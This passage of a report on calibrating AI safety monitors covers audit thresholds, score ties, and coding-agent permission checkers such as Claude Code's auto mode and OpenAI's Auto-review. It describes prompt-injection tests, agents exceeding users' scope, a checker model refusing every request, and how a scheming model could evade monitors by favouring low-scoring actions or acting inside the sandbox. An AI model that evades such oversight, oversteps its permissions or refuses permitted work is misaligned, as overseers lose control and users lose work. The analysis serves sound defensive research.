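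In one test on the split-up tasks, the researchers used 58 harmless transcripts to set each monitor's threshold for a false alarm rate of about 10%, then applied the thresholds to 525 other harmless transcripts. Ten of the 12 monitors flagged between 8.0% and 10.9% of them. One flagged 13.0%, so a team with just enough staff to review the expected false alarms would have had 30% more than it could handle. Another flagged only 1.3% and caught 54% of the harmful transcripts, when a better threshold within the same 10% limit would have caught 86%. Chance explains part of this variation, since a rate of 10% estimated from 58 cases has a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

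### When 300 outputs compete for 100 audits

If a threshold flags more outputs than the audit budget covers, the company has to drop some of the flags. *Adaptive Learning for the Resource-Constrained Classification Problem* (2022) makes this point about classifiers with cost-based thresholds, which are set without regard to how many cases the staff can handle. Dropping flags reduces false alarms, but it can also turn catches into misses. The number of catches lost depends on how the company chooses which flags to drop.

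Suppose the monitor starts scoring a new coding style too high, so that 200 harmless outputs a day score 0.10 instead of 0.01. The threshold of 0.10 now flags 300 outputs a day instead of 100. The same 12 are harmful as before, 8 of the 20 outputs at 0.80 and 4 of the 280 at 0.10.

| How the company picks 100 of the 300 | Harmful outputs found | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First come, harmful outputs spread evenly over the day | 4 | 20% |
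| First come, all harmful outputs after the 100th flag | 0 | 0% |
| At random | 4 | 20% |
| By score, with ties broken at random | 9.1 | 46% |
| By score, if the 200 new flags scored just below the old ones | 12 | 60% |

First-come selection does as well as random selection only if harmful outputs are no more likely to come late than early. If flags arrive steadily throughout the day, the audits run out after eight hours, and nobody checks the flags from the other 16. Random selection gives every flagged output the same one-in-three chance of an audit, but it ignores the monitor's scores. Ranking the flags by score ensures that all 20 outputs scored 0.80 are audited. The remaining 80 audits, chosen at random from the 280 outputs scored 0.10, find on average 80/280 × 4 = 1.1 of the 4 harmful outputs in that group.

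Changing the threshold would not help, because 280 outputs have the same score, 0.10. The monitor flags 300 outputs at a threshold of 0.10 and at most 20 at any higher threshold, which would leave at least 80 of the 100 audits unused.

### Ties at the top of the scale

Ties are most harmful at the monitor's highest score. Suppose a monitor gives that score to all 20 harmful outputs, but also to 15% of the 9,980 harmless ones. Its AUROC is 0.925, which looks good, but even the strictest usable threshold flags 1,517 outputs. With 100 audits a day, the company would have to choose among them at random and would find 1.3 harmful outputs a day on average.

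Pramod and colleagues call this limit a saturation floor. If a share φ of harmless cases gets the maximum score, every threshold that flags anything has a false positive rate of at least φ. A monitor with φ = 15% therefore cannot keep its false positive rate to 10%, however well it ranks the cases that score below the maximum.

The researchers ran 14 monitor prompts on Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight Google model. With false positives limited to 10%, four of the prompts had no usable threshold for the split-up tasks, and nine had none for the planted instructions. At 2%, still twice the audit budget in the running example, even their three main prompts failed in five of six cases. As the table shows, AUROC poorly predicts whether a monitor can stay within a limit.

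| Monitor | Misuse | AUROC | Result with at most 10% false positives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4, rating the whole conversation | planted instructions | 0.521 | impossible, floor of 63% |
| Gemma 4, shown example questions | split-up tasks | 0.839 | impossible, floor of 31% |
| Gemma 4, shown example agent tasks | split-up tasks | 0.907 | impossible, floor of 15% |
| Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta | split-up tasks | 0.913 | recall of 83% |
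| Claude Haiku 4.5, rating the latest action | split-up tasks | 0.946 | recall of 55% |
| Gemma 4, rating the latest action | split-up tasks | 0.953 | recall of 95% |

The last three rows leave out a harder set of harmful transcripts, but on Gemma 4, including that set changed the AUROC by at most 0.012. Llama Guard 4 and the Gemma monitor with a floor of 15% therefore rank transcripts about equally well, but only Llama Guard 4 is usable at this limit.

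Claude Haiku 4.5 had a different problem with ties. It gave a single whole number for each step. A threshold of 9 flagged 14.5% of harmless transcripts, which exceeded the false-positive allowance, and a threshold of 10 flagged none. The researchers had to use 10, so the monitor used none of its allowance and missed 45% of the harmful transcripts. Gemma 4 had almost the same AUROC with the same prompt and caught 95%. Its scores were averages of five answers, which allowed more possible thresholds. The two models differ in other ways too, and Haiku's figures come from a quarter of the transcripts, so Haiku's coarser scale may not explain the whole gap.

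Alfano and colleagues found a milder case in their study of cyber misuse. They compared their own detector, a small classifier that reads the monitored model's internal activations and gives scores on a continuous scale, with language models that read the text and give whole-number scores from 0 to 100. The strictest setting allowed false alarms on 1% of 3,846 harmless validation transcripts, or 38. The activation-based detector flagged all 38 allowed. Kimi K3, one of the language models, flagged only 23, because the next lower threshold would have added a group of transcripts with the same score and exceeded the limit.

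On the test set, the activation-based detector caught 80% of harmful transcripts at this setting and Kimi K3 caught 65%. The unused allowance cannot explain much of that difference, because Kimi K3, with its threshold fixed, flagged slightly more harmless test transcripts than the detector (1.22% against 0.98%). Kimi K3 also ranked transcripts less well. Ties left some of a monitor's allowance unused in this study, but far less than they did for Haiku on its scale of ten.

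### Finer scores and random tie-breaking

A finer scale helps only if the monitor uses the extra values. Averaging five whole-number scores from 1 to 10 gives 46 possible values instead of 10, but the average is still 10 when a monitor answers 10 every time. The Gemma monitor with a floor of 63% was already averaging five answers. The two Gemma prompts with floors of 31% and 15% asked for a probability between 0 and 1, and the model still gave many harmless transcripts the highest value.

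Llama Guard 4 avoids most ties because its score is the probability it assigns to the verdict "unsafe". That probability varies continuously, even among transcripts that would get the same verdict. Pramod and colleagues found that Llama Guard 4 put few harmless transcripts at the top of the scale for split-up tasks.

A finer scale cannot help a monitor that is prompted to rate the wrong thing. In the tests with planted instructions, the harmless transcripts also contained a malicious instruction, but the agent ignored it. A monitor that rated the whole conversation gave 63% of these harmless transcripts a 10. Prompting the same model to rate the agent's latest action instead raised the AUROC from 0.521 to 0.985, and the monitor caught 99.7% of the harmful transcripts within the 10% limit.

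Random tie-breaking works with any scale. Haiku's monitor could flag every transcript with a score of 10 and a random 69% of those with a 9. Its false positive rate would be 0.69 × 14.5%, or 10%, and it would catch 69% of the harmful transcripts that it scored 9, all of which it missed at a threshold of 10. The Neyman–Pearson lemma requires this kind of randomisation at the cutoff. Randomising uses the full allowance but adds no information about which of the tied transcripts are harmful, so it does little for a monitor with a high floor.

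A company can often do better by breaking ties with information it has, such as how much damage each output could do, or by having a more expensive monitor review the tied outputs. Breaking ties by order of arrival brings back the problems of first-come selection.

Counting how many distinct scores a monitor gives is an easy way to check for problems, and it doesn't require knowing which transcripts are harmful. Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor that used up its output limit on reasoning before it reached a score, so their software recorded the lowest possible score instead. The number of distinct scores fell from 303 to 10, and the AUROC fell from 0.967 to 0.500.

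### Two streams and one budget

Miscalibration can direct audits to less risky outputs even when there are no ties and the ranking within each kind of output is perfect. Suppose the company has two streams of outputs, A and B, that share 200 audits a day. Each stream has 100 outputs with a 10% risk of harm and 100 with a 2% risk, and auditors catch every harmful output they check. With correct scores, they audit the riskier half of each stream and, on average, catch 20 of 24 harmful outputs.

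Now suppose the monitor overstates the odds of harm tenfold in stream A. A 10% risk has odds of 1 to 9, which the monitor inflates to 10 to 9, giving a score of 53%. A 2% risk gets a score of 17%. Every output in stream A now ranks above every output in stream B.

| Outputs | True risk | Distorted score | Audits with correct scores | Audits with distorted scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stream A, riskier half | 10% | 53% | 100 | 100 |
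| Stream A, safer half | 2% | 17% | 0 | 100 |
| Stream B, riskier half | 10% | 10% | 100 | 0 |
| Stream B, safer half | 2% | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Expected catches | | | 20 | 12 |

All 200 audits go to stream A and catch 12 harmful outputs. Understating the odds tenfold in stream B would have the same effect. Overstating them tenfold in both streams would do no damage, because a shared budget only requires that a score mean the same thing in both streams.

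The loss also appears suddenly, when the distortion exceeds the ratio of the true odds for the riskier half of stream B to those for the safer half of stream A (49/9, or about 5.4). Past that point, the safer half of A ranks above the riskier half of B. The audit therefore loses no catches if stream A's odds are overstated fivefold, but eight a day if they are overstated sixfold. Real outputs have many different levels of risk, so the loss would normally grow more gradually.

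A developer could easily overlook this error. The AUROC within each stream is 0.68 with or without the distortion, and only the AUROC for both streams together changes, falling from 0.68 to 0.59. The cost-based rule does not reveal the error either. With the same costs as before, every output in stream A is above the 1% threshold, so all 200 audits are still worth their cost. But each of the 100 audits spent on the safer half of stream A averts $100 of expected harm, when it could have averted $500 in stream B, so the company loses $40,000 a day.

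Calibrating the monitor for the two streams on test sets with different base rates could cause such a distortion. A monitor may also react differently to different material. Alfano and colleagues set their detector's thresholds to flag 5% of harmless transcripts overall. It flagged 2.5% of the harmless transcripts from their own synthetic campaign and 6.9% of those from real deployment. For transcripts from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, the figure was 19%, but with a standard error of almost 9 percentage points. These differences do not prove miscalibration, because harmless transcripts from some sources may look more like harmful ones. They do mean that, under a shared threshold, auditors spend very different amounts of time on different sources.

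To guard against this problem, the same researchers set separate thresholds for user requests and the model's own actions, because harmless examples of the two had different score distributions. They then moved both thresholds together until they met the overall limit. At the 5% setting, the detector flagged 10.5% of harmless passages in requests and 10.9% of those in the model's responses. Equal false positive rates make the two thresholds similarly strict, but they do not guarantee that the detector catches as much harm as possible if harm is more common in one category than in the other.

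A company could also give each stream its own quota of audits. With 100 audits per stream, it would catch the full 20 harmful outputs despite the distortion. But suppose the true risk were 10% for all 200 outputs in stream A and 2% for all 200 in stream B. The best plan would then put every audit in stream A and catch 20 harmful outputs, while equal quotas would catch 12. Quotas are therefore a good choice if the company trusts the ranking within each stream more than it trusts comparisons between them.

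### When some harmful outputs matter more

The number of catches is a misleading measure when some harmful outputs do more damage than others. Suppose a harmful output in the original two streams does $5,000 of damage in stream A and $50,000 in stream B. The expected harm per output is then $500 or $100 in stream A, and $5,000 or $1,000 in stream B. All 200 audits should therefore go to stream B, where they catch 12 harmful outputs and avert $600,000 of damage.

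If the monitor overstates the odds tenfold in stream A, the riskier half of that stream appears to have an expected harm of $2,632 per output, so auditors review it instead of the safer half of stream B. They now catch 20 harmful outputs instead of 12, and a company that tracked recall would conclude that its monitor had improved. But the audits avert only $550,000 in harm.

Tax authorities face the same choice on a large scale. In *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022), Black, Elzayn and colleagues worked with the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to analyze data from about 71,900 randomly selected tax audits between 2010 and 2014. They trained models on three quarters of the data and used the rest to simulate auditing the 0.644% of taxpayers each model ranked highest, matching the average audit rate in those years. Some models ranked taxpayers by the probability that they had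 under-reported their tax by more than $200, and others by the expected amount under-reported.

| Ranking | Revenue per year | Audits that found less than $200 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By probability, simple linear model | $6.07 billion | 12.8% |
| By probability, random forest | $3.05 billion | 3.5% |
| By expected amount, random forest | $10.22 billion | 23.3% |
| Perfect knowledge of the amounts | $29.40 billion | 0% |

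A random forest, which averages many decision trees, was the best of these models at finding people who owed something, but it brought in the least money. It picked almost only lower-middle and middle earners, and nobody from the top fifth by income. Ranking people by the amount they were expected to owe more than tripled the revenue, although almost seven times as many audits found nothing owed. It also raised the cost of the audits from $0.08 billion to $0.50 billion, but this increase was small compared with the added revenue.

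Ranking audits is harder still when some take longer than others. If the budget is a number of hours, it makes sense to rank audits by the expected harm they avert per hour. Black and colleagues found that choosing tax audits purely by their return on cost put almost all of them on lower-income taxpayers, whom the IRS can often audit cheaply by post. An AI company that chose audits in a similar way might check many short code changes and few long agent sessions, so it would need reliable estimates of the risk in both.

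Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, simulated yearly audit selection with IRS data from 2006 to 2014. Each year, an algorithm chose 600 tax returns from more than 10,000 and learned the results a year later. Always picking the returns with the highest predicted amounts recovered $43.6 million in total, compared with $12.7 million for random selection.

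Most of that gain came from finding larger sums rather than more under-reporters. The share of audits that found less than $200 fell only from 53.1% to 36.5%, so the ranked audits found about 1.35 times as many under-reporters but 3.4 times as much money. Under-reporting was also very common in this sample, and the ranking matters much more when harm is as rare as in the running example. Random audits are still useful for learning error rates. Estimates of average under-reporting were off by 16% when the algorithm picked only the highest predictions, and by 1.5% when it picked at random.

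The simulation also included a real counterpart to the inflated stream. One version of the algorithm added a bonus to each prediction, with larger bonuses for more uncertain predictions, to gather data on returns that were hard to predict. Predictions were least certain for people with high incomes, so the bonus raised their scores the most and drew more audits to them. This version recovered $42.4 million, within the margin of error of the $43.6 million from the plain ranking. Redirecting the audits made little difference to the total, probably because the returns that gained audits were about as lucrative as those that lost them. In the two-stream example, by contrast, the outputs that gained audits had a fifth of the risk of those that lost them.

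## How does miscalibration change the balance between safety and usefulness?

A company that blocks flagged outputs instead of auditing them prevents harm but loses some harmless work. Safety here means the share of harmful outputs that the protocol stops, and usefulness means the share of harmless outputs that proceed unhindered. If the protocol blocks everything it flags, safety equals recall, and usefulness equals one minus the false positive rate. If auditors review the flagged outputs, safety also depends on how many harmful outputs they catch, and harmless work is delayed but not lost.

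Each threshold gives one combination of safety and usefulness, and these combinations form a curve. The table shows the curve for the graded monitor.

| Block at scores of at least | Harmful outputs stopped | Harmless outputs blocked | Safety | Usefulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 8 | 12 | 40% | 99.9% |
| 0.10 | 12 | 88 | 60% | 99.1% |
| 0.01 | 17 | 983 | 85% | 90.2% |
| 0.001 | 20 | 9,980 | 100% | 0% |

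The area under this curve, the AUROC, is 0.90. Blocking outputs at random gives safety and usefulness that add up to 100%, so a monitor is informative only if the two add up to more than 100% at the points on its curve.

### Ending up at an unintended point

Suppose the company wants to block every output with a true risk of at least 1%. For the graded monitor, the right threshold is 0.10, which gives 60% safety and 99.1% usefulness. If the company reads the scores as probabilities, it sets the threshold at 0.01 and gets 85% safety and 90.2% usefulness. The lower threshold stops five more harmful outputs a day but blocks 895 more harmless ones.

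If the monitor understated the true odds tenfold, the same threshold of 0.01 would block only the 20 riskiest outputs, and safety would be 40%. All these points are on the same safety-usefulness curve, so someone who tracked only safety could mistake inflated scores for a better monitor.

Even the wording of a prompt may shift the scores. Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Change Probabilities*, asked four language-model code reviewers how likely it was that a patch (a proposed code change) would fail its tests. In one version of the prompt, both kinds of error were equally bad. In the other, accepting a failing patch was ten times as bad as rejecting a good one, and the prompt included the matching threshold for rejection, a 9.1% probability of failure. How bad each error is should affect whether a reviewer accepts the patch, but not its estimate of how likely the patch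 is to fail.

The reported probabilities differed between the two versions by an average of 14 to 17 percentage points, in either direction. Most of this was ordinary variation between calls. The difference was only 2 to 7 points larger than between repeats of an unchanged prompt, and for one reviewer the excess could have been zero. But Mistral's model was clearly influenced by the threshold itself. In one set of 80 cases, it reported exactly the stated 9.1% as its probability 37 times, but never in the matched cases without that number.

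### Lowering the whole curve

A distortion can change the curve only if it changes the order of the scores, which can happen when the distortion differs between sources. In the two-stream example, the monitor overstated the odds of harm tenfold in stream A and was correct in stream B. The table shows the results if the company blocks the highest-scoring outputs and breaks ties at random.

| Outputs blocked, of 400 | Safety and usefulness, correct scores | Safety and usefulness, distorted scores |
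| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 42%, 76% | 42%, 76% |
| 200 | 83%, 52% | 50%, 50% |
| 300 | 92%, 26% | 92%, 26% |

With 200 outputs blocked, the distorted monitor is no better than chance, because it blocks all of stream A, which contains half of the harmful outputs and half of the harmless ones. No threshold on the distorted scores gives 83% safety with 52% usefulness.

Correct scores avoid this problem. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) notes that, under suitable assumptions about scores and payoffs, the single threshold that is best overall is also best within every group.

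An overall calibration figure can hide such differences. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.073 for a model's answers to 1,065 questions. The model was underconfident by 0.05 on choice questions with three to five options and overconfident by 0.22 on those with eleven or more. The smaller group barely affected the average, and its error partly cancelled the larger group's.

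Language may have a similar effect. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), a study of African languages, cites concurrent work in which a single confidence threshold accepted English requests more often than requests in other languages. English kept an advantage even when each language had its own threshold, set to give the same error rate, so miscalibration was probably not the only cause.

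Results from Meta suggest that differences between groups matter in practice. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that looks for groups of cases whose scores are too high or too low and corrects each group separately. The method improved ranking, measured by the area under the precision–recall curve, for 76.7% of more than 120 Meta models. A correction that kept the scores in the same order could not have done this. However, the method also uses features of each case, so some of the gain may come from information that the original models had used poorly.

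Mixing sources can also make a test curve look too good. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) warns that a pooled AUROC rewards any score that is systematically higher for one source than another, even if it ranks nothing correctly within either. Suppose a test takes all its harmful outputs from synthetic attacks and all its harmless ones from ordinary work. A monitor that only recognised synthetic text would get a perfect AUROC on this test but be useless on real outputs.

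### Misstating the safety achieved

A company that trusts its monitor's scores can estimate its safety without an audit by adding up the scores above and below the threshold. At a threshold of 0.10, the graded monitor's scores add up to 24 harmful outputs blocked and 18 let through, or 57% safety. The true figure is 60%. The estimate is close only because the scores are too high by similar factors on both sides of the threshold.

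Suppose the monitor gave the 9,900 outputs below the threshold a tenth of their present scores. It would block the same 100 outputs, so safety would still be 60%. But the company would estimate from the scores that only 1.8 harmful outputs got through, and would believe that its safety was 93%.

Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) study this kind of estimate for image classifiers in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*. They warn that raw confidence scores make it too optimistic, and that rare classes add a further problem because classifiers trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident about the common class and underconfident about the rare one. Correcting all scores in the same way can correct the overall accuracy estimate while widening the gap between the classes. If a monitor has the same bias, it will be overconfident that outputs are harmless,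 so the company will underestimate how many harmful ones get through.

### When a monitor is worse than none

Net benefit combines both kinds of error in one number. With N outputs, TP harmful outputs flagged and FP harmless ones flagged,

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t / (1 − t).

Here t is the lowest risk at which an output is worth flagging. In the audit example, t is 1%, so one catch makes up for 99 false alarms.

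At t = 1%, the graded monitor has the following net benefits, multiplied by the 10,000 outputs to give catches per day.

| Policy | Calculation | Net benefit per day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flag nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Flag scores of 0.10 and above | 12 − 88/99 | 11.1 |
| Flag scores of 0.01 and above | 17 − 983/99 | 7.1 |
| Flag everything | 20 − 9,980/99 | −80.8 |

The company therefore makes about four fewer catches a day when it reads the scores as probabilities. At $4,950 each, this is the same $20,000 loss as before, though the monitor is still much better than no monitor.

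Severe miscalibration can reverse that result. Van Calster and Vickers (2015), in *Calibration of Risk Prediction Models*, simulated medical risk models with event rates of 1%, 20% and 70%, using 500,000 patients each time. They started with perfectly calibrated risks, then shifted or stretched them on the log-odds scale, which left the AUROC unchanged. They compared each model's net benefit with that of treating everyone and treating no one.

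Miscalibration always reduced net benefit, and in two situations it could make a model worse than the default policies of treating everyone or treating no one. A model that overestimated risk could be worse than treating no one if the threshold was above the event rate. A model that underestimated risk could be worse than treating everyone if the threshold was below the event rate. Predicted risks that were too extreme could cause either problem, but predicted risks that were too close to the average never made a model worse than the defaults. The losses were smaller for models with better discrimination and for thresholds near the event rate.

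Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, explains these results with a rearranged formula. If s is the share of cases flagged,

net benefit = s × (precision − t) / (1 − t).

A model is therefore better than flagging nothing exactly when its precision exceeds t, and better than flagging everything exactly when the event rate among unflagged cases is below t.

Harm is usually rare, so a reasonable threshold for a monitor is normally above the base rate. Overestimating risk can then make a monitor worse than having no monitor. At a threshold of t = 50%, for example, the inflated monitor from earlier flags everything, and only 0.2% of what it flags is harmful. A monitor whose scores are all too low can miss nearly all the harm, but it can't be worse than no monitor, because every group it flags has a true risk above t.

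Van Calster and Vickers also give a real example of both failures. They built a model on 150 Norwegian patients to predict whether the tissue left after chemotherapy for testicular cancer was benign, then tested it on 315 patients in Indiana. The share with benign tissue was 52% in Norway and 27% in Indiana, and the AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.77. At thresholds up to 15%, the model did worse in Indiana than assuming that everyone had benign tissue, and between 65% and 90% it did worse than assuming that nobody did. Recalibration removed both problems, although they fitted and tested the correction on the same patients.

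The code reviewers tested by Kudum and colleagues failed in a similar way. Half of the patches in the test failed, far above the rejection threshold of 9.1%, so the baseline was to reject every patch, which gave a loss of 1 per pair of patches. Under the 10-to-1 penalties, the reviewers' own decisions had losses between 1.4 and 3.7, so more than one in eleven of the patches they accepted failed. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, gave the most accurate probabilities when the prompt did not mention penalties, but had the highest loss when the prompt mentioned them.

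When the researchers applied the same threshold to the probabilities from the equal-cost prompt, the losses fell to between 1.00 and 1.13. Separating the probability from the decision removed most of the damage, but no reviewer did better than rejecting everything. As with audit costs, only calibration at the threshold in use matters. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* proves this for net benefit when risk rises with the score.

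### Claude Code's auto mode

Companies already face this trade-off in the permission checks for their coding agents. Anthropic's Claude Code originally asked users to approve commands and file changes. In its auto mode, a classifier makes most of these decisions, as Anthropic describes in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

Read-only tools and edits inside the project directory run without a check. Other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier, which originally ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which could persuade it to make a bad decision, or tool results, which could contain malicious instructions.

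The classifier has two stages. A fast filter answers yes or no in a single token and has instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the same model reads the same input again and reasons before deciding. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

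| | False positives, 10,000 real actions | Misses, 52 real overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage clears about 95% of the filter's false alarms, but it also clears about 11% of the filter's correct flags on the overeager actions. This is far better than dropping flags at random, but it still reduces safety.

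The miss rates on real cases are very uncertain. The 17% rate corresponds to 9 of 52 cases, with an exact 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 30%. The 6.6% rate does not correspond to a whole number of cases, so it may be an average over several runs. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the test set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

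Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous and the error rates from the tests apply. Out of 10,000 actions, 10 would be dangerous and 9,990 harmless.

| Per 10,000 actions | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast filter alone | 0.7 | 849 | 1.1% |
| Both stages | 1.7 | 40 | 17% |

The reasoning stage therefore adds about one miss and prevents about 810 false blocks. By net benefit, this is worthwhile if a miss is less than about 780 times as bad as a false block. The increase in misses corresponds to only about five of the 52 cases, so sampling error alone puts this break-even ratio anywhere from roughly 390 to 2,500. The ratio also depends on the assumed base rate, and would be about 77 if one action in 100 were dangerous and about 7,800 if one in 10,000 were.

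A false block usually does little harm, because the agent sees the reason and tries another approach. But after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user. On average, an agent would reach 20 false blocks after about 235 harmless actions at a false positive rate of 8.5%, compared with 5,000 at 0.4%. The fast filter alone would therefore often interrupt long sessions, which auto mode is meant to prevent.

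In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified the action as having the user's consent. For example, it might treat a request to clean up a code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic recommends auto mode as a replacement for running without checks, but not for careful human review of important infrastructure.

### Harder cases and missing rules

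Outside tests of auto mode found much higher error rates on ambiguous tasks. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 128 requests with a clear goal but an unclear permitted scope. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that exceeded the permitted scope, partly because 36.8% of all actions that changed something were file edits the classifier never saw. Among the 160 actions the classifier saw, it missed 70% of those that exceeded the scope and blocked 32% of the permitted ones.

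In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks on newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. They then added the missing rules to each request, such as whose files the agent could delete, and had the checkers judge the same actions again.

| Checker | Safety and usefulness, original requests | Safety and usefulness, rules added |
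| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 46%, 63% | 92%, 98% |
| Codex | 7%, 90% | 74–80%, 97% |
| Qwen Code | 20%, 69% | 80%, 98% |

With the original requests, safety and usefulness summed to between 89% and 109%, so the checkers were close to chance. They could hardly have done better, because 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke rules that were not in the request or in anything the agent had read. These results therefore do not contradict Anthropic's 17%. Both rates depend on how similar the harmful and harmless cases are, and on whether the checker has the information to tell them apart.

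Yang and colleagues also showed that changing the model can shift the balance. They replaced Claude Code's default checker, Claude Sonnet 5, with the stronger Claude Opus 5.5 but kept the old approval thresholds. Misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24, but the new model refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the reasoning stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

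### How well do people catch dangerous commands?

The value of an automatic checker also depends on the human review it replaces. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of 1,053 paid testers who did coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study, but not what it measured.

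Only 143 of 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the command, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed 6 that testers refused. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The comparison does not include false blocks, so it covers safety but not usefulness. The testers also had less reason to be careful than real users, because they were not working on their own projects. But real users may not be much more careful. They approve 97% of permission requests in Claude Code, although they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents.

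Auditors in a control protocol have a different job, which is to review a few suspicious outputs knowing that they are looking for harm, so they should catch far more than 13.6%. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that they catch everything, and the 1% threshold for audits depends on that assumption. The threshold would rise to 7.4% if auditors caught only 13.6% of harmful outputs, and to 20% if they caught 5%.

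If fatigue explains the decline over a session, false alarms also reduce safety, because an inflated monitor that sends auditors hundreds of harmless outputs could make them worse at recognising the harmful ones.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's Codex has a similar system. It does most of its work in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited permissions. When it needs to act outside the sandbox, a separate agent reviews the request. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of the system's use inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer alternative, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

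The approval rate was about 99% of reviewed actions but 99.93% of all actions. The better measure of usefulness depends on whether unchecked actions count as part of the work. The same problem makes it hard to compare Auto-review's figures with Claude Code's false positive rate of 0.4%.

Trębacz and colleagues measured approval on requests that users had approved, so they counted every denial as a mistake. If those users were as careless as Anthropic's testers, some of the denials were probably correct.

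The researchers measured safety mostly on synthetic cases. Auto-review denied 90.3% of overeager actions. It also denied 99.3% of actions in which planted instructions led to running malicious code, stealing secrets or uploading data. That figure falls to 90.2% when deletions and data tampering are included, although the researchers often agreed with Auto-review's assessment that the missed cases were not serious. On a harder monitoring benchmark, Auto-review rejected at least one action in 96.1% of harmful sessions.

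### What these tests show about an untrusted model

Company tests can measure usefulness well because harmless actions are plentiful. With 10,000 actions, the 95% confidence interval for auto mode's false positive rate of 0.4% is about 0.3% to 0.5%. This estimate should also roughly hold for an untrusted model doing similar work, as long as its harmless actions look like a trusted model's.

The tests are less informative about how to choose outputs to audit. At one dangerous action per 1,000, auto mode would flag about 48 of 10,000 actions. A company that could audit 100 actions a day would have 52 audits left after checking those, and it could not use a yes-or-no verdict to decide which actions to check next. It could pick at random from the roughly 810 actions that the fast filter flagged and the reasoning stage cleared, but only about one of those is dangerous, so the 52 audits would find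 0.07 dangerous actions a day on average. A calibrated score might do much better, but neither company reports a calibration curve for its checker.

These miss rates also do not measure how often an untrustworthy model would get past a monitor. Anthropic tuned its classifier to overeager behaviour and honest mistakes, in which the agent is not trying to hide anything. A model that was trying to hide harmful actions could favour the kinds that the monitor scores lowest, so the monitor's miss rate could be far higher than its average on a fixed test set. Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review does not protect against scheming, meaning a model that strategically hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless, or act inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check its actions.

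Tests with hostile cases come closer, but a lower miss rate is hard to interpret without the false positive rate. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks and helped Anthropic strengthen it. The miss rate, measured partly on attacks that Anthropic had never seen, fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic does not report how the changes affected false positives on ordinary work, so the classifier may have improved or simply become stricter.

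A control protocol has to work even when the monitored model does not resist harmful instructions, but in other tests the model's own good behaviour prevents most of the harm. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, to test whether planted instructions could make coding agents do harm. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But even without auto mode, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%, so auto mode's classifier had almost nothing left to catch.

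## How well calibrated are the language models used as monitors?

Most evidence on monitors' calibration comes from research on related tasks. Some studies measure how confident a model is that one answer is better than another, and others count a monitor's wrong yes-or-no verdicts. Only a few test the probability a monitor assigns to an output being harmful. The results also depend on how the researchers obtained the model's score.

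### Four ways to get a score

The simplest way to get a probability from a monitor is to ask for one. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models as detectors of reward hacking, or gaming a test or reward instead of doing the task. Each model read a transcript, reasoned about it and stated a probability of reward hacking from 0 to 100.

The meaning of a monitor's score depends on the prompt. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software tasks, uses a language-model judge that gives each run a "suspicion score" from 0 to 1. Honest work scores about 0, the first action that looks like an exploit scores about 0.3, and a deliberate bypass of the tests in the finished product scores at least 0.85. This scale measures severity, so a judge that is certain an agent read a solution file and did nothing worse should score the run at about 0.3, even though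 the probability that the agent read the file is 1.

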